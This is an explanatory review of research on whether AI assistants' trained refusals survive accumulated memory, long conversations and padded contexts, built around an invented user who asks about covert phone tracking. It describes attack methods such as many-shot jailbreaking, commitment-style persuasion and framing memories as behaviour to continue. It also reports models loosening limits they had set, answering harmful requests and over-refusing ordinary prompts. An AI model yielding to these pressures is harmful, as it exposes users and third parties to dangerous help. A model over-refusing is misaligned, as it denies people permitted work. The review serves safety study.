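# Refusals and Safety Behavior in AI Assistants That Accumulate Memory

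## How assistants remember, and what their safety training covers

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that read text and produce what comes next. Developers train these models in safety behavior: refusing harmful requests, warning, pointing people toward help and, where a model can act on a computer, checking before it does something risky. Most of that training, and much of the testing, uses fresh conversations, where the model reads only a single request or a short exchange. But ChatGPT and Claude now carry information from one session (a conversation or agent run, from an empty history to its end) into later ones, so the model may read a request along with months of history.

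Whether a refusal learned on fresh conversations still holds when a request comes with accumulated history depends on what the model learned and what the product gives it to read. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, but a long conversation is only one way a model can receive information from the past.

### How a model learns to refuse

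OpenAI described how it trains its models in a 2025 post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. The company starts with a base model that can already predict text and fine-tunes it on ideal responses, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to make such responses more likely. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and the weights shift toward answers that score well. When the prompt is a harmful request, a refusal should score well.

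Safety training data can be very simple. *TRACE* (2026), a method for keeping models safe over conversations of many turns (a turn is one message and its reply), uses 400 training examples. Each consists of a harmful request, a safe response to prefer and another response to reject. The preferred responses include 222 distinct refusals, and their median length is 14 words. The model therefore learns, roughly, to answer a harmful request with a short, safe response. None of the examples contains a multi-turn dialogue. *TRACE* explicitly assumes that what the model learns will carry over to later turns, but the data doesn't guarantee this.

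Training a model on a few hundred requests can teach it to refuse thousands of others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of over-refusal, attributes this spread to the resemblance among harmful requests. Refusals also spread to normal prompts, and the probability of refusing them reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of training. If refusal does spread by resemblance, memory might make it less likely, because a harmful question that follows a page of notes about someone's job and family resembles the training requests less than the question alone does. This inference needs testing.

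Single requests probably dominate because they are easy to write and one answer is easy to grade. A conversation needs a second speaker, and nobody can list every history a user might bring. But models trained on single requests can be much less safe in conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) compares training methods for models that handle both images and text. Two 3-billion-parameter models with single-turn safety training scored 73.2 and 73.5 for safety on single requests, but 26.9 and 23.8 in multi-turn tests. Multi-turn training improved safety in both settings, so the drop isn't inevitable. These models are far smaller than the ones behind the big assistants, and the tests covered turns within a conversation, not memory across sessions.

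Large developers test longer conversations as well as single requests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports single-turn tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, along with conversations in which another Claude model plays a user whose persona, objectives and tactics policy experts have specified. On suicide and self-harm, the model gave harmless answers to 99.3% of risky single requests, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the multi-turn conversations (±14 points). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a conversation fails if any part of it fails. With the system prompt of the claude.ai app (the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads first), the multi-turn figure rose to 94%. Anthropic says it is still working on how well the model maintains a safety judgment through a long conversation, and its reviewers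 saw that the model sometimes loosened limits it had already set.

Anthropic ran those tests both without a system prompt and with the claude.ai prompt, and it doesn't mention saved memories in its description of them. It says on its help page that it evaluates memory for safety, but gives no results there. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety tests of agents with memory typically check whether the agent gets through one scenario safely, whereas a deployed agent handles many unrelated tasks over weeks or months.

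Trained refusal is only one of a product's safety layers. When OpenAI described its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it listed refusals alongside offline abuse detection and classifiers that screen for unsafe content. It also said it had improved how its safeguards, meaning all these layers together, handle context across conversations. Anthropic's figures above exclude the extra production layers, so they reflect the model's behavior more than what a customer would encounter.

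### Memory is text

The weights of a deployed model do not change while it talks to a user. OpenAI may use personal chats to improve its models if the user's settings allow it, but that is separate from how an assistant remembers a user between conversations. Shlok Khemani (2026), who spent a year reverse-engineering assistants' memory systems, writes in *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* that the software updates a stored profile, which shapes the next conversation, and that the learning takes place entirely outside the weights.

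Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, put the simplest version in a formula. Let *M* be the stored statements about a user and *q* the new question. The model receives the prompt

*p* = [*M* ∥ *q*],

where ∥ means "followed by", and it draws its answer from the probabilities that its weights assign to possible replies to *p*. In a fresh conversation *M* is empty and the prompt is *q* alone. The weights are the same in both cases. Everything the model reads before its next answer, remembered or new, is its context, and memory can weaken a refusal only by changing that context.

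The text in *M* comes in several forms, and they preserve quite different things.

Within a session, the model works from a running transcript of everything it and the user have written. Reopening an old chat restores the whole transcript, but by default none of it carries over to a new chat. Khemani recalls that in 2023, ChatGPT users who wanted continuity copied the text across by hand.

When a transcript outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, the software can replace the older part with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced another way for its coding tool, Codex, to preserve and retrieve context. Summaries can also carry information from one session to the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process that goes through a user's chat history and keeps an up-to-date picture of the person.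 Khemani found that his own ChatGPT profile was almost 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and had 16 sections.

A summary can keep the gist of a conversation but lose how firmly anyone meant what they said. Khemani used ChatGPT to compare holidays in Thailand and Turkey, then went to Thailand, but his profile recorded both trips as having happened. A model that reads the profile later cannot tell that he only considered Turkey. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "silently authoritative" for this hazard, in which a passing exchange comes back as though it were established knowledge.

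Saved facts are a shorter form of memory. ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in 2024, gave the model a tool for saving single facts, such as that the user is vegetarian, and added the list to later conversations. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now similarly saves individual topics during chats, while an older version, still available to some Enterprise customers, rewrites one summary every 24 hours. By default, Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health.

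*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 real memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it to the researchers. In 96% of cases, the researchers detected no request from the user to remember anything; the system had saved those entries on its own. Of all the entries, 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said, and 52% contained psychological information, for instance that a user fears failure, particularly over big career decisions.

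Retrieval systems look up past conversations on demand. Claude can search a user's past chats and bring relevant material into the current one, and according to Khemani, ChatGPT has a tool that returns summaries of past conversations. The search determines what is carried over. An excerpt can keep the original wording but leave out the surrounding messages, including any in which the user explained or took back what they had said.

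Finally, the model can write short memory notes for itself to read in later sessions. These notes matter most for agents, which act through tools as well as chatting. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe agents such as OpenClaw that keep notes in plain files and read them back directly, without a summarizer or search step. The notes keep their exact wording, but they are the model's version of events, which can be broader than anything the user said. They also record what the agent did, so the agent can later treat an earlier action as a procedure to follow.

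It is hard to establish whether an assistant's own past answers carry over into new chats. In September 2025, Willison's *Claude Memory* quoted Khemani's finding that ChatGPT's record of recent conversations included only the user's messages, not the replies. This relieved Willison, who starts a new chat to get rid of bad context when a model goes wrong and had feared that memory would bring that context back. But the finding predates the current designs. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats among the sources of memory without distinguishing the two speakers, and Anthropic's help page refers to searching previous conversations as a whole. Neither company promises there that only the user's messages are kept. A summary of a conversation may well include what the assistant agreed to do, so the 2025 finding is no longer safe to rely on.

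### What can carry over

Nora is an invented user who runs a small courier firm. In her first session, she asks the assistant for a script that logs the locations of the firm's delivery phones. The drivers know about the tracking and have agreed to it, so the assistant is right to write the script. In the second session, some weeks later, she talks for two hours about a breakup, and the assistant responds kindly. She mentions that she is tired of disclaimers, and it saves a note that she prefers direct answers without warnings. In the third session, she asks how to track a phone's location without its owner noticing, but doesn't say whose phone it is.

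In a new conversation, a well-trained model should decline, or at least ask whose phone it is and whether the owner has agreed. Nora's history could undermine that response in three ways.

One is prior compliance. If the context contains the old script, or a note that the assistant built Nora a location logger, the new request looks like the next step of a job already under way. Another is rapport. A refusal now breaks with a warm tone, and a warning goes against a preference she has stated. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post that user memory can in some cases worsen sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them), though it had no evidence of a broad increase. The last is framing. "Nora manages company phones" is true and harmless, but it makes covert tracking look like fleet management.

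The form of the memory determines which of these carry over between sessions. A reopened transcript preserves framing, rapport and prior compliance. A list of saved facts preserves framing very well and rapport mainly as a stated preference, but it may contain no record of what the assistant once agreed to do. An agent's notes are well suited to preserving prior compliance. So a product that really did drop the assistant's own answers would prevent much of the carryover of prior compliance, but it would not affect framing.

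History can also push a model toward caution rather than compliance. For example, a model that connected the breakup with the request for covert tracking would have better grounds for caution than one that saw only the request.

### The no-memory baseline

To learn whether memory changed an answer, researchers need to compare it with the answer the model would have given without memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* page gives an example of this comparison using a harmless question about what to buy for automatic flash in underwater photography. ChatGPT produces a general checklist without memory, but recommends a particular flash trigger for the user's camera and housing when it has memory.

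Al-Tawaha and colleagues use this comparison to measure safety. They give the same model the same request twice under the same settings, once with the text its memory system retrieves and once without it. They count a violation as memory-induced only if another language model, acting as judge, flags the answer with memory as unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be matched to something in the retrieved text. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 91% of 855 checked pairs.

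They also show that without the baseline, violations can be wrongly blamed on memory. They ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering the period when it was heading toward collapse. Violations accumulated over the months both with and without memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

The paired count has its own weakness when a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering any harmful request unsafely, with or without memory. Out of 100 requests, it will still answer about 9 unsafely with memory and safely without it (100 × 0.1 × 0.9), and about 9 the other way round. Requiring the harmful content to be traceable to memory removes some of these false alarms. The alternative is to compare the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get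 a harmful answer, with and without memory. Chance differences then cancel out on average, and the comparison also counts cases where memory made the model more careful.

A run without memory also can't show which part of a history changed the assistant's response, or whether any added text of the same length would have changed it. Finding out in Nora's case would take four more runs of the third request: one with only the fact about company phones, one with only the preference for no warnings, one with only the old script, and one with an unrelated history of the same length.

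The choice of test requests matters as much as the pairing. Al-Tawaha and colleagues use one random set of requests and one set that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, and they warn against reading results on the second set as rates in real use. The same caution applies to *PersistBench*, where the median model failed on 97% of the sycophancy samples. Pulipaka and colleagues had searched for combinations of memory and question that reliably made models fail, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's memories would cause failures.

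## How earlier answers in a conversation shape the next one

Prior compliance is easiest to study inside a single conversation, because the assistant's earlier answers stay in the context word for word. Suppose Nora asks for the location script and then for covert tracking in the same conversation. Before the assistant answers the second request, it rereads its script and any explanation it gave. Several research groups have measured the effect of earlier answers by changing the history while keeping the final request the same. Most found that assistants tend to respond as they did earlier in the conversation, but some recent experiments found conditions in which this tendency disappears or reverses.

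### Continuing a pattern

Language models can learn a task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations. The model continues the pattern by translating the next English word. The same ability helps with summaries, arithmetic and reasoning, so developers want to keep it.

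A run of compliant answers also forms a pattern. If the context holds several harmful requests, each followed by a helpful answer, that pattern favors another helpful answer even though the model's training favors a refusal. Chat software labels each passage as coming from the developer, the user or the assistant, and these labels probably strengthen the effect. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that in training, the passages marked "assistant" usually show the model behaving as it should. Imitating earlier assistant passages is therefore normally safe, and a model has had few chances to learn when it isn't.

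Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this kind of influence with a harmless task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. Then they edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. At turn 100, models made more mistakes when the history contained more mistakes, although its length was the same. Bigger models were no less affected, but models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Arithmetic mistakes aren't safety failures, but the design is unusually clean because only the quality of the earlier answers changed.

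### The many-shot curve

In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured the same influence on refusals. They varied how many examples of harmful answers a model had in its context before it received a harmful request. With 5 examples, Claude 2.0 did not give harmful answers, but with 256 it did so consistently. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral showed the same trend. All of these models are now old, and the result belongs to history, but the formula that Anil and colleagues fitted to it is still a good way to think about what safety training does and doesn't change:

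−E[log *P*(harmful answer after *n* examples)] = *C* · *n*^(−*a*) + *K*

The left side is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, averaged over many requests. It is large when that answer is very unlikely and falls toward zero as the answer becomes certain. *C* sets how unlikely the answer is to begin with, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly examples make it more likely. *K* is the lower limit of the left side, however many examples are added.

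An example with invented numbers shows why the difference between *C* and *a* matters. If *a* = 0.5, *K* = 0 and *C* = 8, the right side after 4 examples is 8/√4 = 4, and the probability is e^(−4), or about 2%. The probability rises to about 14% after 16 examples and 37% after 64. Doubling *C* to 16 quadruples the number of examples needed to reach each of these probabilities. Halving *a* instead has a much larger effect at the higher probabilities, and reaching 37% would take 4,096 examples rather than 64.

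| Examples (*n*) | *C* = 8, *a* = 0.5 | *C* = 16, *a* = 0.5 | *C* = 8, *a* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |

These percentages describe the typical probability of one particular answer. They are not the share of users who would receive something harmful.

The safety training that Anil and colleagues tested had the effect shown in the middle column. They tracked models through ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then through training aimed at this weakness. *C* rose each time, so a harmful answer became less likely on a fresh request, but *a* stayed almost the same. More training of the same kind would delay the failure without preventing it. They found similar curves on harmless tasks such as trivia and commonsense questions, and suspected that the same mechanism produces both. If so,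 it would be hard to remove harmful in-context learning without also losing the useful kind.

The variety of the examples mattered as well as their number. Examples of discriminatory answers alone did not make a model help with deception, but examples from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. Real histories are more likely to be narrow, like the first set. Nora's assistant, for instance, has one old script on one subject, which is weak evidence that it answers everything.

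The curve's direction is better established than its exact shape. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, also from 2024, compared several formulas and found that curves that level off at both ends fit real models better than the plain power law does. Anil and colleagues had shown that a simplified model of the attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones) would produce a power law, but the Bayesian paper concludes that in-context learning can't really work that way. The worked case above therefore helps explain what *C* and *a* mean, but it is a poor tool for predicting results at untested lengths.

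### What later experiments found

Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, but they disagree with the 2024 result about training. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and long runs of bad answers that ended in a proper one. The training flattened the slope substantially and removed it on some test sets. With 48 bad examples in the context, the retrained model almost never followed them, and it also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

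The two results may be compatible. Anil and colleagues trained on runs of up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on runs of 8 to 49 or more and tested on no more than 48, so their tests stayed within the range of lengths used in training. Perhaps a model learns to resist patterns only up to about the length of those in its training. Ackerman and Panickssery kept their prompts within 8,192 tokens, too few to check this with hundreds of examples.

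Larger and newer models still have this problem. In an adversarial test of GPT-5.4, *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 94% as the number of harmful examples increased from zero to five. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures in adversarial conversations to the accumulated dialogue rather than to any single message. *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that handle images, found more harmful answers in longer dialogues. Those models were also more likely to fail after describing a sensitive image in their own words, which fits the idea that a model's own text has an especially strong influence on its later answers.

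A single earlier answer can make a model much more likely to comply with an objectionable request. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven techniques of human persuasion on three reasoning models in 126,000 conversations. In one technique, commitment, the conversation history showed the model answering an easier, related request before the objectionable one. That earlier answer raised average compliance from 47% to 83%. The researchers deliberately chose requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, for which changes in compliance are easiest to detect. The same history might have much less effect on a request that a model always refuses. The models could be persuaded despite their reasoning, which sometimes mentioned the persuasion attempt.

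Answering a harmless question can also make a model more likely to refuse the next request. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for an unfavorable opinion about a kind of real institution, such as which one best fits a given criticism. In some conversations, the model first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. All nine models complied less often with the later request in those conversations, by 18 percentage points on average. A sober factual answer may set a pattern in which an accusation looks out of place, but Jordan's experiment doesn't establish the reason.

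The effect of an earlier refusal differed by model. After Claude Opus 5 had refused a more extreme version of a request, it complied with the milder version 66% of the time, compared with 29% in a fresh conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 25% in a fresh conversation to 2% after a refusal. Jordan tentatively suggests that a model stays consistent with its own previous turn, so the effect depends on how much the refusal covered. A model that refuses to declare an extreme ranking objectively true can still consistently give a hedged opinion, but a refusal to provide instructions also covers a smaller set of the same instructions. When Jordan tested requests for usable material of that kind, an earlier refusal never significantly raised compliance. The large increases came from 60 similarly worded questions about opinions, so they are poor evidence about dangerous requests.

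A refusal that stays in the context may well protect against attacks later in the conversation. Jordan cites an analysis by Singhania and colleagues (2025) in which attacks succeeded in only 6.6% of conversations whose first answer was a refusal, down from 54.7%. That comparison is observational, so the requests refused at first may be ones the model would have kept refusing anyway. When Anil and colleagues placed examples of refusals ahead of 205 harmful examples, the attack success rate fell only from 61% to 54%, so a few refusals may have little effect against a long run of compliance.

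Models can also correct a bad answer when a user asks them to check it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested agents in two-turn conversations where following a rule conflicted with what an employee wanted. With most of the models tested, agents that had broken the rule often corrected themselves when the employee merely asked them to double-check, while agents that had followed it kept their answer 80% to 100% of the time. The GLM model was an exception, tending to abandon its good answers and repeat its violations. However, a user who wants a harmful answer has no reason to ask for a check.

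### A hundred steps of pressure

Most of these conversations are short, but *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) followed conversations for up to 101 steps. The study used two harmful requests and three models with public weights (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B). One request asked for medical guidance that should come from a professional, and the other concerned weapons.

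A second copy of the model under test played the user, so both sides had the same abilities. This copy was instructed to keep pursuing the original request. Salmani and Lewis number the messages by depth, with the opening request at depth 0, the assistant's answers at odd depths and the simulated user's replies at even ones. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every answer safe or unsafe.

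For short conversations, the researchers explored every branch of a tree. The assistant wrote two alternative answers to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two replies to each, and both sides kept branching until depth 11, the assistant's sixth answer. Each tree contained 2^11 = 2,048 paths, and the researchers grew ten trees for each pairing of model and request. In one tree, for Llama with the medical request, nearly all the early answers were safe, but only about 45% were safe by depth 11.

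A full tree to depth 101 would be too large to generate, so for long conversations Salmani and Lewis sampled 50 unbranched conversations per tree. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,500 conversations per pairing. The table shows the share of answers that the classifier labeled safe.

| Model and request | First answer | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
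| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Safety fell in all six pairings, and the lowest rate was 0.15, for Gemma with the medical request. The decline began around depth 3 or 4, and safety fell more in the first 11 steps than in the next 90.

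A long conversation gives a model more chances to fail, but that alone can't explain the table. If each answer had an independent 90% chance of being safe, at least one failure in 51 answers would be almost certain, but the share of safe answers at each depth would stay at 90%. Either something carries over from one answer to the next, or the user's messages become harder to refuse.

Simple persistence could explain much of the drop in safe answers. If a tenth of the conversations in which the assistant was still refusing gave way at each answer, and the assistant never recovered after giving way, 0.9^6, or about 53%, would still be safe after six answers. That is close to the observed figures at depth 11. After 51 answers, fewer than 1% would still be safe, but the observed figures range from 15% to 44%. So if something like this happened, many assistants must have recovered, or some conversations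 must have been much more resistant than others. Averages at each depth can't distinguish between these possibilities. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations measure the time to the first unsafe answer and whether the model recovers after partial compliance.

Salmani and Lewis checked whether the simulated user had become more aggressive. Llama Guard generally rated more of the user's messages safe as the conversations went on, and from about depth 30 or 40 the share stayed near or above half, while the assistant's answers grew less safe. An assistant that reacted only to the latest message should have given safer answers. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the history matters, because earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe answers remain in the context. But they caution that it does not show that accumulated context is the only cause. A message can look harmless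 to a classifier and still further the harmful goal, for instance by asking the assistant to go on. The number of turns, the repeated requests and the assistant's earlier answers also grew together, and unlike Sinha and colleagues, Salmani and Lewis did not edit the answers while holding the rest fixed.

The study has other limits. The branches of a tree share their early messages, so 2,048 paths are far from 2,048 independent trials. With ten trees, the first-answer figures for the short conversations rest on only 20 answers per pairing. One classifier did all the labeling, with no human check, and a long hostile history may influence its labels too. The models are small, and the study used two requests, too few to show how common the decline is. The simulated user was also relentless, unlike Nora. The study is good evidence that a model can score high on its first answer and low on later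 ones, but weaker evidence about why.

### When memory keeps a summary

Everything above applies directly to a reopened chat, because reopening it restores the whole transcript. Anthropic's prefilling tests examine roughly this situation by having a model continue an existing conversation. But a profile built from saved facts such as "Nora manages company phones" supplies close to zero examples for the many-shot formula.

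In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the best indication of what happens when the same content arrives in a different form. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice about finance or extreme sports, either as examples of how an assistant answers or as excerpts from documents. Then they asked unrelated questions, most of them harmless, and counted how often the answers were reckless or otherwise misaligned. About 31% of answers were misaligned after the examples, compared with fewer than 1% after the documents, which contained the same advice word for word.

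The experiment measures bad advice on other subjects, not compliance with a harmful request, so it bears on refusals only indirectly. It suggests that harmful text in the context is not enough to produce misaligned answers, and that the model also has to treat it as behavior to continue. When Liu and colleagues put the bad advice in the assistant's own earlier turns, in a genuine multi-turn history, only 0% to 4.8% of later answers from Gemini and Grok 4.1 were misaligned. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the figure to about 50% for Gemini and to between 19% and 35% for Grok. The same kind of instruction produced no misaligned answers when the context contained documents of matching length with harmless advice.

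Another retrieval test resembled an assistant searching its stored history. Gemini received a mix of harmful and safe documents and answered questions on the same topics. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of the finance answers and 2.6% of the sports answers were unsafe. When it presented them as something to continue, the figures were 18.8% and 54.5%. If this holds for personal memory, the sentence a product uses to introduce memories could matter about as much as their content. For example, a model might treat memories introduced as "background about the user" as evidence, but treat those introduced as "how you usually respond to this user" as a pattern to continue.

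A summary that leaves out the old answers can still be unsafe. Liu and colleagues replaced the examples with a written description of a misaligned persona, and the description caused more misaligned answers than the examples did in all three subject areas they tried. In finance, the rate was 69% with the description and 41% with the examples. A one-sentence memory note about how the assistant behaves could therefore influence it as much as many transcripts would. The persona in the test was openly harmful, and a description of a safe one had no such effect. Nora's note that she prefers direct answers without warnings lies somewhere between the two, and the experiment doesn't show how close it is to either.

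Susceptibility also varied considerably between models. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In Gemini, the finance examples worked best in groups of two to eight, and their effect weakened in longer contexts as the model began to refuse. The many-shot curve, by contrast, rose steadily, but the two studies measured different failures in different generations of models.

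Summarizing an earlier session can remove information that would make later answers safer, as well as information that would make them riskier. Suppose Nora's assistant had refused to help with covert tracking, but the summary recorded only that she had asked about phone tracking for work. The summary would keep the business framing but lose the refusal that might have made the next answer more cautious. Even a short summary can preserve the refusal, such as "declined to help track a phone without the owner's knowledge."

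None of these experiments carried a history into a new session, so the size of the carryover is unknown. Salmani and Lewis's design could be adapted to measure it. At depth 11, researchers could continue some conversations unchanged, restart others from an automatic summary and restart the rest from nothing, then make the same harmful request in each. If safety after a summary were near the first-answer rate, the wording of the old answers would have caused most of the decline. If it stayed near the depth-11 rate, the summary would be preserving enough of the old conversation to keep refusals weak.

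## Whether sheer length weakens refusals

If two hours of talk about her breakup make the assistant less likely to refuse to help Nora covertly track a phone, the reason could be something in those messages or simply the thousands of extra words the model has to read. Salmani and Lewis's conversations can't separate these explanations, because they accumulated unsafe answers as they grew longer. Other researchers separate them with padding, which means adding varying amounts of text unrelated to the request.

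### How unrelated text could dilute attention

A model's attention mechanism consists of many small units called attention heads. For each new token, a head gives every token in the context a score, *s*, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token *j* = e^(*s*ⱼ) / Σ e^(*s*ₖ)

The denominator sums over every token in the context, so each added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a safety instruction has 100 tokens that each score 3, and unrelated tokens score 0. The instruction gets about 67% of the head's attention among 1,000 unrelated tokens, 17% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. These numbers are invented, and a real head could compensate by scoring the instruction higher. With 100,000 unrelated tokens, a score of about 7.6 would restore the 67% share. Training on long texts may therefore counteract the tendency toward dilution.

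A trained refusal doesn't need a written instruction, because training has changed the model's weights. But the model still has to recognize that a request is harmful, and the words that reveal this also compete for attention. When a product puts memory between its standing instructions and the new request, the instructions end up far from the request, which stays at the end.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested this arrangement on Qwen3.5-4B, a small recent model. They put safety instructions in the system prompt, then text from free books on Project Gutenberg, and finally a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals). The instructions worked well when they were close to the jailbreak but became less effective as the amount of book text grew. Eventually the model resisted less often with the instructions than it did with the same amount of book text and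 no instructions. Defenses that altered the model's internal processing at every token remained effective at all the lengths tested.

This fits the idea that written instructions lose influence with distance, but dilution alone can't explain the whole result. An instruction that receives no attention should have no effect, yet these instructions ended up worse than having no instructions. Qwen3.5-4B also uses full attention in only one of every four layers, so the equation above describes only part of the model.

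Padding also dilutes the harmful part of a text as it makes the text longer. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of how safety filters fail on long inputs, uses a control that separates the two effects. Its main test places a passage among harmless filler, in texts of up to about 32,000 words. In the control, copies of an unsafe passage replace the filler, so the text is just as long but the unsafe part isn't diluted. A filter that did worse with the filler than with the copies would have more trouble with dilution than with length, although repetition also gives it more chances to detect the passage. Researchers could adapt this control to test a chat model's refusals.

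### When Refusals Fail

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of how length affects agents. The researchers used AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to do harmful jobs, such as fraud or disinformation, with simulated tools. The benchmark's public set has 44 tasks, each in four versions. They chose the easiest version, which gives detailed instructions and names the first tool to call, so that failures would more likely come from the padding than from the task. They also ran benign tasks for comparison. A rubric scored how much of each task the agent completed, and a language model judged whether the agent had refused.

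The padding consisted of random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks. The researchers placed it either before the task, to imitate a context full of past interactions, or after it. They tested lengths from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens where the model supported them, and up to 800,000 for GPT-4.1-nano. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

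| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Halved on benign tasks; fell to about a third on harmful ones |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero on benign tasks by 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's maximum length | Fell by 10 percentage points on benign tasks |
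| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stayed low on harmful tasks |

In the models that accept a million tokens or more, performance on both benign and harmful tasks had fallen by over 50% at 100,000 tokens, according to the paper's abstract. It fell most suddenly in Grok 4 Fast, between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and more gradually in GPT-4.1-nano. Grok's refusal rate clearly fell too, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The 10% figure comes from the abstract, while the results section describes the rate at 200,000 tokens as half its original level, which would be about 40%.

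Length can therefore raise refusals as well as lower them, and a rise doesn't necessarily mean the model has become safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals didn't come from safety training. GPT-4.1-nano refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000 while its performance kept getting worse, which doesn't look like growing caution. A model whose performance has degraded may decline more often, whatever the task.

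An agent that fails at a harmful task has not necessarily refused it. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful tasks, but it could no longer complete even the benign ones, and this inability limited the harm. If a model stayed capable at that length but its refusals still weakened, it would not have this limit. Answering a question like Nora's also takes much less skill than completing a chain of tool calls, so poor performance on agent tasks is little evidence that a model is safe in chat.

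A rough calculation for GPT-4.1-nano separates the effects of refusals and lost ability. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, and its score on benign tasks halved. Multiplying the two changes gives 0.60/0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.32, close to the observed fall to a third. Lost ability therefore accounts for somewhat more of the drop than refusals do. The calculation is approximate because models sometimes refuse benign tasks too, so refusals may explain part of the fall in the benign score.

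Some agents refused only after they had begun to use their tools, and longer contexts increased the proportion of these delayed refusals, especially for Grok. By the time it refuses, such an agent may already have gathered information or taken a harmful step.

The refusal figures in the table come from tests that placed random tokens after the request, whereas personal memory is readable text that usually comes before it. Both differences affected performance. GPT-4.1-nano did better on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction rather than random tokens, and both its performance and Grok's fell more slowly when the padding came first. The ChatGPT profile that Khemani found was also far shorter, at almost 4,000 tokens rather than 100,000, although a reopened transcript or an agent's log could reach that length. But Grok's refusals began to fall after only 5,000 tokens, so short contexts aren't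 automatically safe.

The researchers accessed the models through outside services that may have applied their own filters. They did not test any Claude models, and the four models they did test are now at least a year old.

### The George Washington University formula

In October 2026, news outlets reported that physicists had found a formula for when a chatbot tips from good answers into bad ones. Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system* identified the source as a paper by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University, published in *Patterns* on October 8. The idea dates from *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025). The formula implies something other than dilution, although the university's *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI* (2025), released with the earlier version, described the model's attention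 at the tipping point as "stretched too thin".

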